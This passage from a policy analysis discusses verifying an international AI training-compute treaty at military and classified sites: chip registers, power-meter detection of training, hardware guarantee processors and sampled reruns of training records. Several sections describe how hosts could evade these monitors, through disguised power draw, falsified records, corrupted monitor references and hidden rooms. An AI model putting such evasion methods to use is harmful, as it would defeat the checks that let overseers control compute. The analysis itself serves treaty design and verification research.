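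| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times assume that each chip processes 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, or about 989 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier calculation for 16 chips.

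For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines closely follow the times in the third column. If a run on 1,000 chips started on the first day, inspectors would arrive on day 10, shortly before it reached 10^24 FLOP. But this works only for the smallest cluster in each band. A cluster of 9,000 chips has the same deadline but would reach 10^24 FLOP in only 1.3 days. For the largest sites, even an inspection on the first day would be late, which is presumably one reason Scher and colleagues want governments to be tracking all clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement starts. The agreement could also bar any site from beginning or continuing a run above the monitored threshold until the agency has confirmed the site's entry in the register, which would give a ministry that wanted to keep training a reason to declare early.

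The appendix also contradicts Article V, which gives states 120 days for everything. By year 2, a cluster of 99 chips could have finished six runs of 10^24 FLOP. Two years makes sense for finding chips that belong to small companies and universities, but a government should know what its own departments have bought. A drafter could keep the 120 days for state-owned clusters and allow two years only for private clusters smaller than 100 H100-equivalents.

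Declared data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are if the agency can secure and monitor them, while clusters with fewer than 1,000 move into larger facilities. The appendix has no general rule for sizes in between. Owners keep ownership of their chips and can use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### Following new chips from the factory

Under Article VI, the agency coordinates monitoring of each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. The monitoring also covers high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. If the agency can't track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips. The Executive Council may also cap yearly production, so that no state can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

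The industry is concentrated enough to make this plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also set a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. It provided for thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving the site and sometimes X-ray them.

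Production tracking helps detect secret military projects because armies rarely make their own advanced chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so an inspector can compare a ministry's register with the sellers' records.

Those records are less complete for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Military chips could be in the untraced group or counted in a cloud company's total. The agency would therefore know much more about the chips a military buys after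 the agreement than about those it already had.

### Sorting a defence ministry's computers

Governments do not normally publish how many AI chips their armed forces hold, but the kinds of computer those forces use are well known. The table applies the MIRI draft to each kind, with some additions where the draft gives no clear answer.

| Holding | Above the limit? | Stay or move? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapons simulation computers | Yes | Stay, as declared facilities |
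| Classified cloud regions run by contractors | Yes | Large sites stay, and clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents move into them |
| AI data centres on military land | Yes | Large existing sites stay behind a separate fence, and new ones go elsewhere |
| Servers in ships, shelters and headquarters | Only with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Surplus chips go to a declared facility |
| Chips built into vehicles | Sometimes, because of the wording | Stay, under a special rule |

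El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a real example of the first kind. American weapons scientists use it to simulate nuclear explosions. It has about 44,500 AMD MI300A processors, each with a peak speed of about 981 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.99 H100-equivalents. The whole machine therefore comes to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At half its peak speed it would need

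T = 10^24 / (0.5 × 44,000 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 46,000 seconds,

or about 13 hours, to reach the strict threshold. It would probably train a model less efficiently than that, but even at a tenth of its peak speed it would finish in under three days.

A computer built for weapons physics is therefore one of the places where a government could break the training limit most quickly, so it has to be on the register from day 1. Moving it would achieve little, since it depends on its own power supply, cooling and security-cleared staff. The draft's goal of keeping AI chips apart from other computer hardware can't be met here, because each MI300A combines an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator in one package, but states only have to "aim to" separate them.

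Getting nuclear powers to accept checks on their weapons computers would be harder. The nuclear test ban left states free to model explosions on computers, and their weapons laboratories rely on these simulations. Under the MIRI draft, the agency could require a machine to be switched off if it could not adequately verify what the machine was doing. A nuclear power would be unlikely to sign that without an agreed method for checking these computers, which the rules on monitoring inside classified sites would have to provide.

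Classified cloud regions are groups of data centres, cut off from the public internet, that a company runs for defence and intelligence customers. They may soon be far larger than the weapons computers. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, part of it in its secret and top-secret regions. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that could power roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 30 El Capitans, although civilian departments would use some of the capacity.

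These sites can mostly stay in place. The draft would probably treat several buildings in a region as one cluster because the links between them are fast, so the register should list each building separately. The contractor and the government customer should each submit a list. A difference between the two lists would be an early warning, and penalties under its own country's law would give the contractor a reason to get its list right.

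Servers in the field are simpler to classify but awkward to move. A warship with three eight-chip servers has 24 H100-equivalents, which is over the limit. It can't meet the airport rule, and every voyage would count as a transfer requiring 14 days' notice. The navy couldn't move one server to another ship to get under the limit, because Article V forbids states to split clusters for that purpose. It would have to move eight chips ashore to a declared facility and could keep the other 16 aboard.

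The definition works oddly for vehicles. Suppose each armoured vehicle carries one chip with a tenth of the speed of an H100 and 64 gigabytes of memory. Twenty-one of these vehicles in one depot have the combined speed of only about two H100s, but their 1,344 gigabytes of memory make the depot a covered chip cluster. Read literally, the rule on transfers would then oblige the army to announce when the vehicles drive out. And because Article VI tracks new chips until someone installs them in a declared cluster, a new chip for a vehicle would have no lawful destination.

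Drafters should exempt chips that stay fixed inside a working vehicle or weapon and aren't connected to other chips for training. The state would report yearly totals of these chips by type, without their locations. The exemption should limit spare parts, because an army could otherwise order thousands of boards "for vehicles" and mount them in a rack. A chip should lose the exemption as soon as it is removed from its vehicle or weapon.

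### AI data centres on military land

The United States is inviting companies to build on its military bases. An Army call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). In late November 2026 the Army offered private developers 25-year leases at nine bases in nine states, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. It prefers power plants with commercial data centres attached and will accept proposals until 18 January 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The offer appears to be part of a programme, begun in February, to bring private investment into defence infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

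The Army describes these data centres as commercial, so their location on a base is weak evidence that soldiers will use them. But inspectors would find a company's chips on a base as hard to reach as the Army's own, because a commander could turn inspectors away to protect something else there.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspections are much harder because inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to AI. They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years, though they call their estimates preliminary and assume that governments badly want an agreement.

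The cost of putting a data centre somewhere other than a military base depends mainly on whether it has already been built. At the nine Army bases, choosing other land would still be cheap. The Army would lose some investment and a source of emergency power. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) explains that developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. But the Army will also consider power plants without data centres, so it could get the electricity without hosting the chips. Once a company has built on a 25-year lease, moving the data centre would mean compensation and a second building.

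When the ministry moves an existing cluster, its smallest cost is the lost use of the chips while they sit idle. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 2,000 of them cost about $62 million. If the chips last four years and the move keeps them idle for three months, the ministry loses roughly $4 million worth of use. The new building and its power supply would probably cost much more, as would guards, secure links to the old base and cleared staff for a second site. Separation would make little sense for El Capitan, because it was put where the weapons scientists are.

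A workable rule would therefore bar new AI data centres from sensitive bases and let large existing ones stay if they have their own fence and an entrance that inspectors can reach without crossing the rest of the base. If the Army goes ahead, its leases should give treaty inspectors a right of access from the start. International inspectors have already worked at two of the nine sites, Pine Bluff Arsenal and Blue Grass Army Depot, where they monitored the United States' destruction of chemical weapons.

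### Is the register a target list?

Defence ministries will object that a register would show rivals which computers the military depends on, and that consolidation would put those computers in fewer places. A single missile, saboteur or cut power line could then do more damage.

Scher and colleagues accept the vulnerability and treat it as an advantage. They worry about breakout, in which a state openly or secretly abandons the limits and tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it. If rivals can disable the chips, the state is less likely to succeed and so has less reason to try. This argument is stronger for very large training runs than for small ones. On the timetable's assumptions, a machine like El Capitan would pass 10^24 FLOP in about six hours, before any government could decide what to do. It would need nearly nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which leaves time for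 warnings and, if they fail, for action.

But this answers only the part of the objection about AI limits. In an ordinary war over territory, an enemy could use the same register to attack computers that were planning supply routes and had never been used to break a rule. The state with the better missiles would gain more from the exchange of lists, and both sides might feel pressure to strike first.

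How much the register reveals depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan's address is public. For sites like these, the register adds details about the chips but gives an attacker little help with targeting. The location of a cluster of 50 chips in a command bunker, however, may be secret. Consolidation partly solves this by moving the chips out of the bunker, but the bunker then depends on a remote link that an enemy could cut. A ministry that finds this unacceptable can keep up to 16 H100-equivalents there undeclared.

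States have exchanged such lists before. The START I treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union came with a classified agreement to share the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. An AI treaty could likewise restrict who may read the military entries and forbid attacks on declared facilities. A complete ban on attacks would remove the deterrent that Scher and colleagues want, so the protection could lapse for a site that the agency finds in serious violation. States would argue over who may make that finding, because it would remove the site's protection from attack.

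A state could also reveal its register piece by piece. Scher and Thiergart describe cryptographic escrow, in which a state encrypts its full declaration, hands it over in a form it can't later change, and opens single entries on request. If a ministry lists 200 sites and gives false chip counts for ten, inspectors who pick 20 entries at random and visit those sites have about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one of the ten. Inspectors can't find a site the ministry left out by sampling the register. But if another state points to a suspicious building, the ministry has to open an entry for that address or admit that none exists.

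Controls on the chips themselves might eventually make a list of addresses unnecessary. Timing a chip's replies to several servers reveals its general area, though no more than that, since the delay limits how far away it can be. A more ambitious design puts the AI chip in a sealed box with a small trusted processor that enforces the rules and disables the chip if anyone opens the box. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that checks location would take one to two years to develop, and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected secure ones to take another two to five years.

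Military networks make these controls harder to use. A chip with no internet connection can't respond to remote servers, although someone could bring it a renewable operating licence on a physical drive. A ministry would also suspect that a foreign-designed processor might leak data or switch off the ministry's computers in a crisis. The MIRI draft gives some grounds for that suspicion, because it lists remote deactivation by the Executive Council among the possible tools. Engineers can fit the boxes only to chips they can find, so some kind of register has to come first.

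### Signs that a declaration is false

An inspector can start with simple bookkeeping. Suppose sales records show that a ministry bought 5,000 H100s. Its register lists 4,600, and the agency holds destruction certificates for 250, which leaves 150 unaccounted for. Those 150 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 78 days. The ministry may have lost a delivery note, but it has to show the chips or explain where they went.

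Serial numbers give more precise clues, such as the same number turning up at two sites or belonging to a chip that the maker shipped to another customer. But printed numbers are easy to copy, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers don't stand up to a determined adversary. A secret key inside the chip, or a physical irregularity that nobody can reproduce, is better evidence. Inspectors should also count chips at several sites on the same day, so that a ministry can't move the same chips from site to site ahead of them. If a site has only AI chips, they can compare its electricity use with what the declared chips should need.

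A ministry might split a cluster to avoid declaring it. If it puts 16 chips on each of four floors of one building, the draft treats them as one set because they are in the same place. If it spreads them over four towns, inspectors can look for a single purchase order, fast cables between the sites, or an unusual number of offices with 15 or 16 chips. None of these proves a violation, since people who know about a limit of 16 will naturally buy up to it. Chips that move every few weeks are more suspicious, because Article V forbids rotation to defeat monitoring.

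A late register is the easiest failure to detect, and also the easiest to excuse, because ministries will say that they are still reviewing what they may disclose, and in the first months this will often be true. The response should depend on the size of the site. A two-week delay matters little for a cluster of 20 chips, but a site with 10,000 could complete a dozen prohibited runs in that time. While the ministry finishes the register, inspectors should count the chips at the larger site and check that training has stopped there.

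## How to verify training limits inside classified facilities

After counting a ministry's chips, inspectors still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Two articles of the MIRI draft deal with this. Article IV requires a great deal of openness and inspectors' approval for individual training runs. Article VII governs the continuous monitoring of chips and makes allowances for secrecy. A drafter has to decide how both articles should apply when an intelligence service wants to train a model.

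### Approval in person or monitoring from a distance

Suppose an American intelligence service wants to train a translation model on intercepted phone calls, using 10^23 FLOP. That is a tenth of the strict threshold and ten times the monitored one. Under Article IV, the United States would have to report the run to the agency in advance, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The agency's staff could look through the intercepts under supervision but not copy them. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training and for the finished model.

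It is hard to imagine an intelligence service agreeing to this, because the recordings show whom it listens to and which ciphers it can break. A Chinese service would object to an American inspector for the same reasons.

Article VII(5) instead lets the agency adapt its checks to a site's sensitivity by automating more of them, giving foreign inspectors less physical access and tightening security during visits. For the same intelligence service, the agency might use meters on the power supply, sealed cameras at the doors and a machine that reports only whether the site has kept the rules.

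The two provisions are compatible because Article VII(5) relaxes the monitoring of chips but not the approval of runs. Read literally, the draft would let the service use finished models and train small ones under light monitoring, but Article IV would apply in full as soon as the service planned a run above 10^22 FLOP. In practice, this would either prevent classified programmes from training between the two thresholds or tempt them to do so without reporting it. Article VII(5) also doesn't entitle a sensitive site to weaker checks overall, because Article VII(3) requires hardware to be switched off if the agency's methods can't provide enough assurance.

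Article IV leaves some room for compromise. The agency's staff may review code and data "through secure mechanisms" that the agency approves, and the two inspectors must be at the facility but not necessarily in the room with the data. They could therefore sign based on a result from a trusted machine at the site, though the reliability of that signature would depend on the verification methods used.

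### Two things to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the checks on a known data centre into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the declared work and that they did no other significant work. Few methods can do both. Repeating part of a declared run can show that its record is true, but it can't reveal a run that is missing from the records. A power meter may show that the chips did extra work, but not what the work was for.

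| Method | What inspectors learn | What the host can keep secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat meters | When chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Data and code | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Slow links between chips | How the chips are wired | The computation | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Sealed cameras and visits | Whether hardware moves | The computation | Usable now |
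| Security features in chips | Which program ran | Data and model, if the chip is secure | On sale, but too weak against a state |
| Guarantee processors | Whether the chips kept agreed rules | Nearly everything else | Design stage |
| Hashed records with reruns | Whether sampled records are true | Data and model, if the rerun machine is secure | Research prototypes |
| Switching off | That the chips are idle | Everything on them | Usable now |

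Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods still needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Classified sites are therefore the hardest case, because their operators want to restrict the physical access that would compensate for immature technology.

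### Meters for power and heat

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange their results, about once a second. The site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle, while answering users' questions produces no such steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in simulated readings from a facility-wide power meter. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise at least roughly doubled the compute needed for training.

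An electricity meter on the incoming cable is a promising way to detect training at a military site because it reveals little else. But the method detects a rhythm in power use, which other work can also produce. A weapons simulation that advances in repeated time steps might cause a false alarm, and nobody has yet tried the method on readings from a real data centre.

A probe on the power cable of a single chip picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded one NVIDIA H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, got similar accuracy from the chips' own counters. Unlike an external probe, those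 counters would let a state that controls the software send inspectors old readings.

The most promising monitor for a secret site may be one that needs no examples of prohibited training. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does permitted work, and software later flags anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within a few seconds. However, if the operator secretly trains during the reference recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the machine during that recording, even if they never came back.

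False alarms would also be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 an hour, so the agency would have to combine readings from many chips before it questioned anyone.

Meters are much worse at measuring how much computation took place. The energy used at a site is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0,

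where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h the energy each kind costs per operation, and E_0 the energy for cooling and other overheads. The meter shows only E. The cost of an operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. The most hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out is

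C_h = ((r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE_0) / r_h,min,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, ΔE_0 is the uncertainty in the overheads, and r_h,min is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The machine's speed sets a second limit, since the hidden work also has to fit into the time available.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work power readings could fail to reveal on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors using a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. With several added restrictions, including inspectors rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 0.059.

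Even that could let a large site hide a lot of computation. Ten thousand H100s can perform at most 8.5 × 10^23 16-bit operations a day. If the hidden fraction of 0.059 also applied to them, an operator might hide 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day and pass the strict threshold in 20 days. Meters are therefore more useful for detecting training than for enforcing a limit on its total compute. Heat readings can serve as a check, since nearly all the electricity becomes heat, but temperatures change too slowly to show the rhythm of training.

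A sensitive probe could also reveal more than the host wants to disclose. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design and even the parameters of models from physical signals. But their own detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 samples, so a host could insist on a meter that samples much less often.

### Slower links, cameras and other physical limits

Chips that train one model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of 16-bit corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of one gigabit a second would take about 19 minutes, whereas a training step normally takes about a second. A written answer to a user is only a few kilobytes. Slow links can therefore prevent large-scale training while still letting people use finished models.

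Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment and would not need to see the code. But on the assumptions used for the register's timetable, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. Smaller groups would be safer, though they might not run the largest models well. Better methods of training over slow links would also weaken this limit.

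Slow links suit a hall where an intelligence service only runs finished models, but not a weapons laboratory, because large physics simulations need fast links just as AI training does. For such machines, Article VII offers the option of restricting the precision of their calculations. Weapons physics relies heavily on 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a machine confined to 64-bit work would train models much more slowly. This is still not enough for the largest machines. El Capitan has performed about 1.8 × 10^18 64-bit operations a second in benchmark tests, and at that speed it would pass 10^24 operations in about a week.

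Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that would take a digital fingerprint of all this traffic. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the host could use a passive splitter in the optical cable to read everything sent to them. The inspectors could later pick some fingerprints and have a secure facility check the data behind them. Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The gateway is meant to stop a company from getting the results of hidden work out of the building. An intelligence service might use its results inside the same building, without sending them through the gateway.

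Cameras are the most familiar of these tools. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. In a classified data centre, cameras could record the doors, loading bays and cable routes without capturing screens or faces. The host could store the footage on site under a joint seal and open it only after an alarm. The footage would show whether anyone had moved chips or added cables, but not what the chips computed. Detecting such changes would help keep the other measurements valid.

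### Chips and boxes that vouch for their own work

Some chips can already certify which program they ran. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to derive a private key for signing statements. Anyone can check a signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. Data inside the protected part of the chip stays hidden from both outsiders and the computer's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

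This arrangement is weak between rival states because the signatures prove nothing if the manufacturer mishandles its keys or a government makes it do so. China would have little reason to believe certificates from an American company about an American intelligence service, and the United States would have as little reason to believe Huawei's about a Chinese one. The technology also has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers often can't repair such faults in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

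The sealed box that could report a chip's location could also check what the chip computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all data and instructions to and from the chip pass through a small processor in the box, called a guarantee processor. Ideally, the processor's design would be public. If someone tried to open the box, it would erase the key it needs to sign statements.

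*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the idea to military data centres. Such a centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only minimal statements of compliance, such as confirmation that no training run at the site exceeded 10^24 FLOP in March. Outsiders would not learn what the models were for, what data they used or how well they worked. In principle, this resolves the conflict between Articles IV and VII(5) better than any other method, but only if nearly every chip at the site is in such a box, because the processors cannot monitor chips outside the boxes.

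The two sides also have to trust the boxes. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they design them jointly. If cooperation fails, each box could instead contain two processors, one from each bloc, which must agree before anything leaves. For illustration, they assume the extra cost rises from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. No finished system has appeared yet, so an agreement that took effect in 2027 would have to begin without one.

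### Checking a secret run by repeating parts of it

Inspectors can test a training record without reading it by having a machine repeat randomly chosen parts. The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file, but that doesn't reveal what the file contains. For the translation model, the procedure could work like this:

1. The intelligence service divides the run into 10,000 segments. For each one, it saves the state of the model at the start and at the end, along with a list of the data used.
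2. It gives the inspectors a hash of each segment's files as training proceeds, so it can't rewrite them later.
3. Only then do the two sides choose segments, using random numbers that neither side can control.
4. The service loads those segments onto a trusted machine at its own site. The machine confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the recorded one.
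5. The inspectors learn how many segments matched. The machine never leaves the building, because its memory has held intercepts.

*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific work, follows much the same steps. It makes the random choice after each pass through the training data, so the trainer can delete the other saved copies to avoid running out of storage. It also measures how closely the repeated segment matches the recorded one, since a rerun may not reproduce every digit.

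The chance of catching at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the share of segments that are false and k the number that the machine repeats. If 2 percent are false and the machine repeats 150,

P = 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

The inspectors would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding something wrong. Repeating 150 of 10,000 segments takes only 1.5 percent of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in a little over a day.

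That result assumes that the choice of segments is random and the service can't predict it, and that the machine detects every false segment it reruns. If it detected only half of them, the chance of catching one would drop to 78 percent. The share of false segments matters even more. If 0.2 percent of segments were false, 150 reruns would catch one only 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 1,500 reruns for the same 95 percent chance.

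The calculation also covers only segments that the service recorded. To look for missing work, inspectors have to compare the records with the total time the chips were available. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records account for 7 million, the other 200,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training, which is 70 times the monitored threshold. The chips may have been idle or under repair, and power readings can help inspectors check this. But because a gap of less than 3 percent could hide that much training, the records at large sites would have to be very complete.

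The closest working prototype, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), was designed for a less adversarial setting. It keeps signed records and repeats random training steps so that researchers can prove which data they used. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it slowed a large test run by at most 19 percent. But the fast version is secure only if the trainer can't tamper with a protected program on the trainer's own computer, and a government with its own chip engineers might be able to. Purely mathematical proofs wouldn't have this weakness, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for training on this scale.

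The machine that repeats the segments is the hardest part to agree on. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and operate a small computing cluster in a room that the host guards and shields against radio signals. At an American site, Chinese inspectors would have to trust the machine, so they could bring one made in China. The Americans would control everything that left the room and could destroy the machine at the end. If its chips differed from those used in the original run, the service would have to adapt its code, and the comparison would need a wider tolerance.

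A rerun also can't show whether the code used only approved training techniques, as Article IV requires. To check this, inspectors could read the code themselves while only the machine handled the data. This seems fair for the translation model, because its main secret is in the recordings. An army whose secret is a new training method would find it much harder to accept.

### Switching chips off and keeping them off

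If none of this satisfies the agency, Article VII(3) requires the site to switch the hardware off. That is also the easiest state to verify, because a busy cluster of 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts and one that is off draws almost nothing. Inspectors no longer need to know how much energy each operation uses, and they learn nothing about what is stored on the machine. The host can disconnect the power supply, inspectors can seal the switches, and a meter and camera can confirm that nobody has reconnected it.

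The burden falls entirely on the host. An intelligence service might tolerate an idle training hall if it could keep using finished models elsewhere. A nuclear weapons laboratory that relies on its main computer probably would not. Scher and colleagues accept that until remote monitoring is secure, chips will have to be either monitored continuously on site or powered off. At a classified site, the host would therefore have to choose between admitting foreign monitors and leaving an expensive machine idle.

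A drafter can soften the choice between stronger checks and a shutdown by applying it to parts of a site. Inspectors could seal three of four halls until the host accepted stronger checks, leaving the fourth in use. The drafter should also specify who decides that assurance is insufficient and how soon the host can appeal. Otherwise a rival could use the clause to shut down computers for other reasons.

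### How nuclear inspectors measured objects they could not see

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the IAEA could verify plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Some of this material was still in the form of weapon components, whose mass, shape and exact composition were secret. The IAEA's ordinary instruments would have revealed those secrets to inspectors from other countries.

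The three parties settled on an information barrier. Technicians would place a closed container in front of radiation detectors connected to a computer inside a shielded enclosure. The computer would compare the readings with agreed limits and light a green or red lamp. It would check only a few things, such as whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. If anyone opened the enclosure during a measurement, the system would shut down and lose its data.

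Engineers have built such systems. In August 2000 American laboratories demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a real plutonium weapon component. Russian engineers at Sarov later built another and demonstrated it in 2009. The three parties also drafted a model legal agreement. In September 2002 they announced their work was complete, but neither country went on to place material under the system.

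The reasons seem to have been more political than technical. Both countries had changed presidents since 1996, and the new governments showed less interest in the project. No treaty obliged either country to submit material, so both were free to drop the project without breaking a promise. An AI treaty can avoid this by including the obligation from the start and letting engineers improve the equipment afterwards. A treaty that only promised to develop verification methods for military sites could easily end the same way.

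The project also exposed a problem common to all such devices. The host needs to know that the box leaks nothing, while the inspectors need to know that the green lamp depends on what is in the container. Either side could alter the box if left alone with it. One answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The box that has measured a secret object stays with the host.

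AI verification is easier than nuclear verification in one respect, because both sides can read the checking program in advance and compare copies digit by digit. It is harder in most others. A host produces its own training records and could falsify them, but it can't change the radiation that plutonium gives off. A machine that repeats training is also far more complicated than a radiation detector, so it has many more places to hide a fault.

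The nuclear example suggests how to amend Article IV. A new paragraph might read:

> At a facility the agency has designated sensitive, inspectors may base their approval of a training run on a result from equipment that the host and the inspecting states have accepted. The host shall give inspectors the training code and an estimate of training compute, but need not show them the training data. If the equipment cannot produce a result, the run shall not begin or, if already under way, shall stop.

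The last sentence gives the host a reason to keep the equipment working. The amendment would still require the foreign inspector to come to the site, and the agency's right to demand the finished model would need a matching change. For a classified run, the agency could instead have the model tested on the trusted machine at the site.

### How failures would show

An intelligence service will fear most that its secrets will reach the inspectors' governments. It might discover a leak only when a target changed its ciphers or stopped using a phone, and by then it couldn't easily tell whether the inspectors or a spy was responsible. The host can look for earlier signs by measuring how much data leaves the trusted room. A pass-or-fail result needs only one bit, so a message of several megabytes would be a clear warning. The host can also plant harmless false details, each used nowhere else, in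 the data that the trusted machine handles, and watch for them abroad.

Faulty or altered monitoring equipment may appear to work normally. In Kimpson's tests, a monitor with a badly chosen reference missed every hidden training episode and raised no alarm during permitted work. When Kimpson gave it examples of known training, it flagged only 0.17 percent of them, while a working monitor flagged 100 percent. Any agreement should require regular tests of this kind, although a monitor with one form of corrupted reference still passed. Using two monitors from different suppliers provides another check, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

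Physical examination also helps, but a small sample can miss many altered devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors take apart one device in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique for checking chips is good enough against a highly capable adversary. An agency should therefore not base its judgement of a site on one kind of device.

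A declared site could also have a hidden room with more chips that shares the declared halls' power supply and cooling. Signs of one would include floor plans that don't match measured distances, cables that lead nowhere on the drawings, or more electricity entering the site than the meters in the declared halls record in total. At a 50-megawatt site, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would use only about 2 percent of the power, so the meters' error would need to be smaller than that. Because a hidden room might hold a secret unrelated to AI, inspectors could ask for a narrow check, such as a reading of the power going into the room, before demanding entry.

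Most warnings will be ambiguous at first. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors begin by asking for clarification, then move to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and only then demand a temporary pause or impose penalties. At a classified site, the treaty should set a deadline for each step, because a host can claim that it needs more time to protect its secrets. A large cluster could finish a prohibited run while the dispute continues, so inspectors may have to seal its power supply until the dispute is resolved.

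## How to find facilities that a state has not declared

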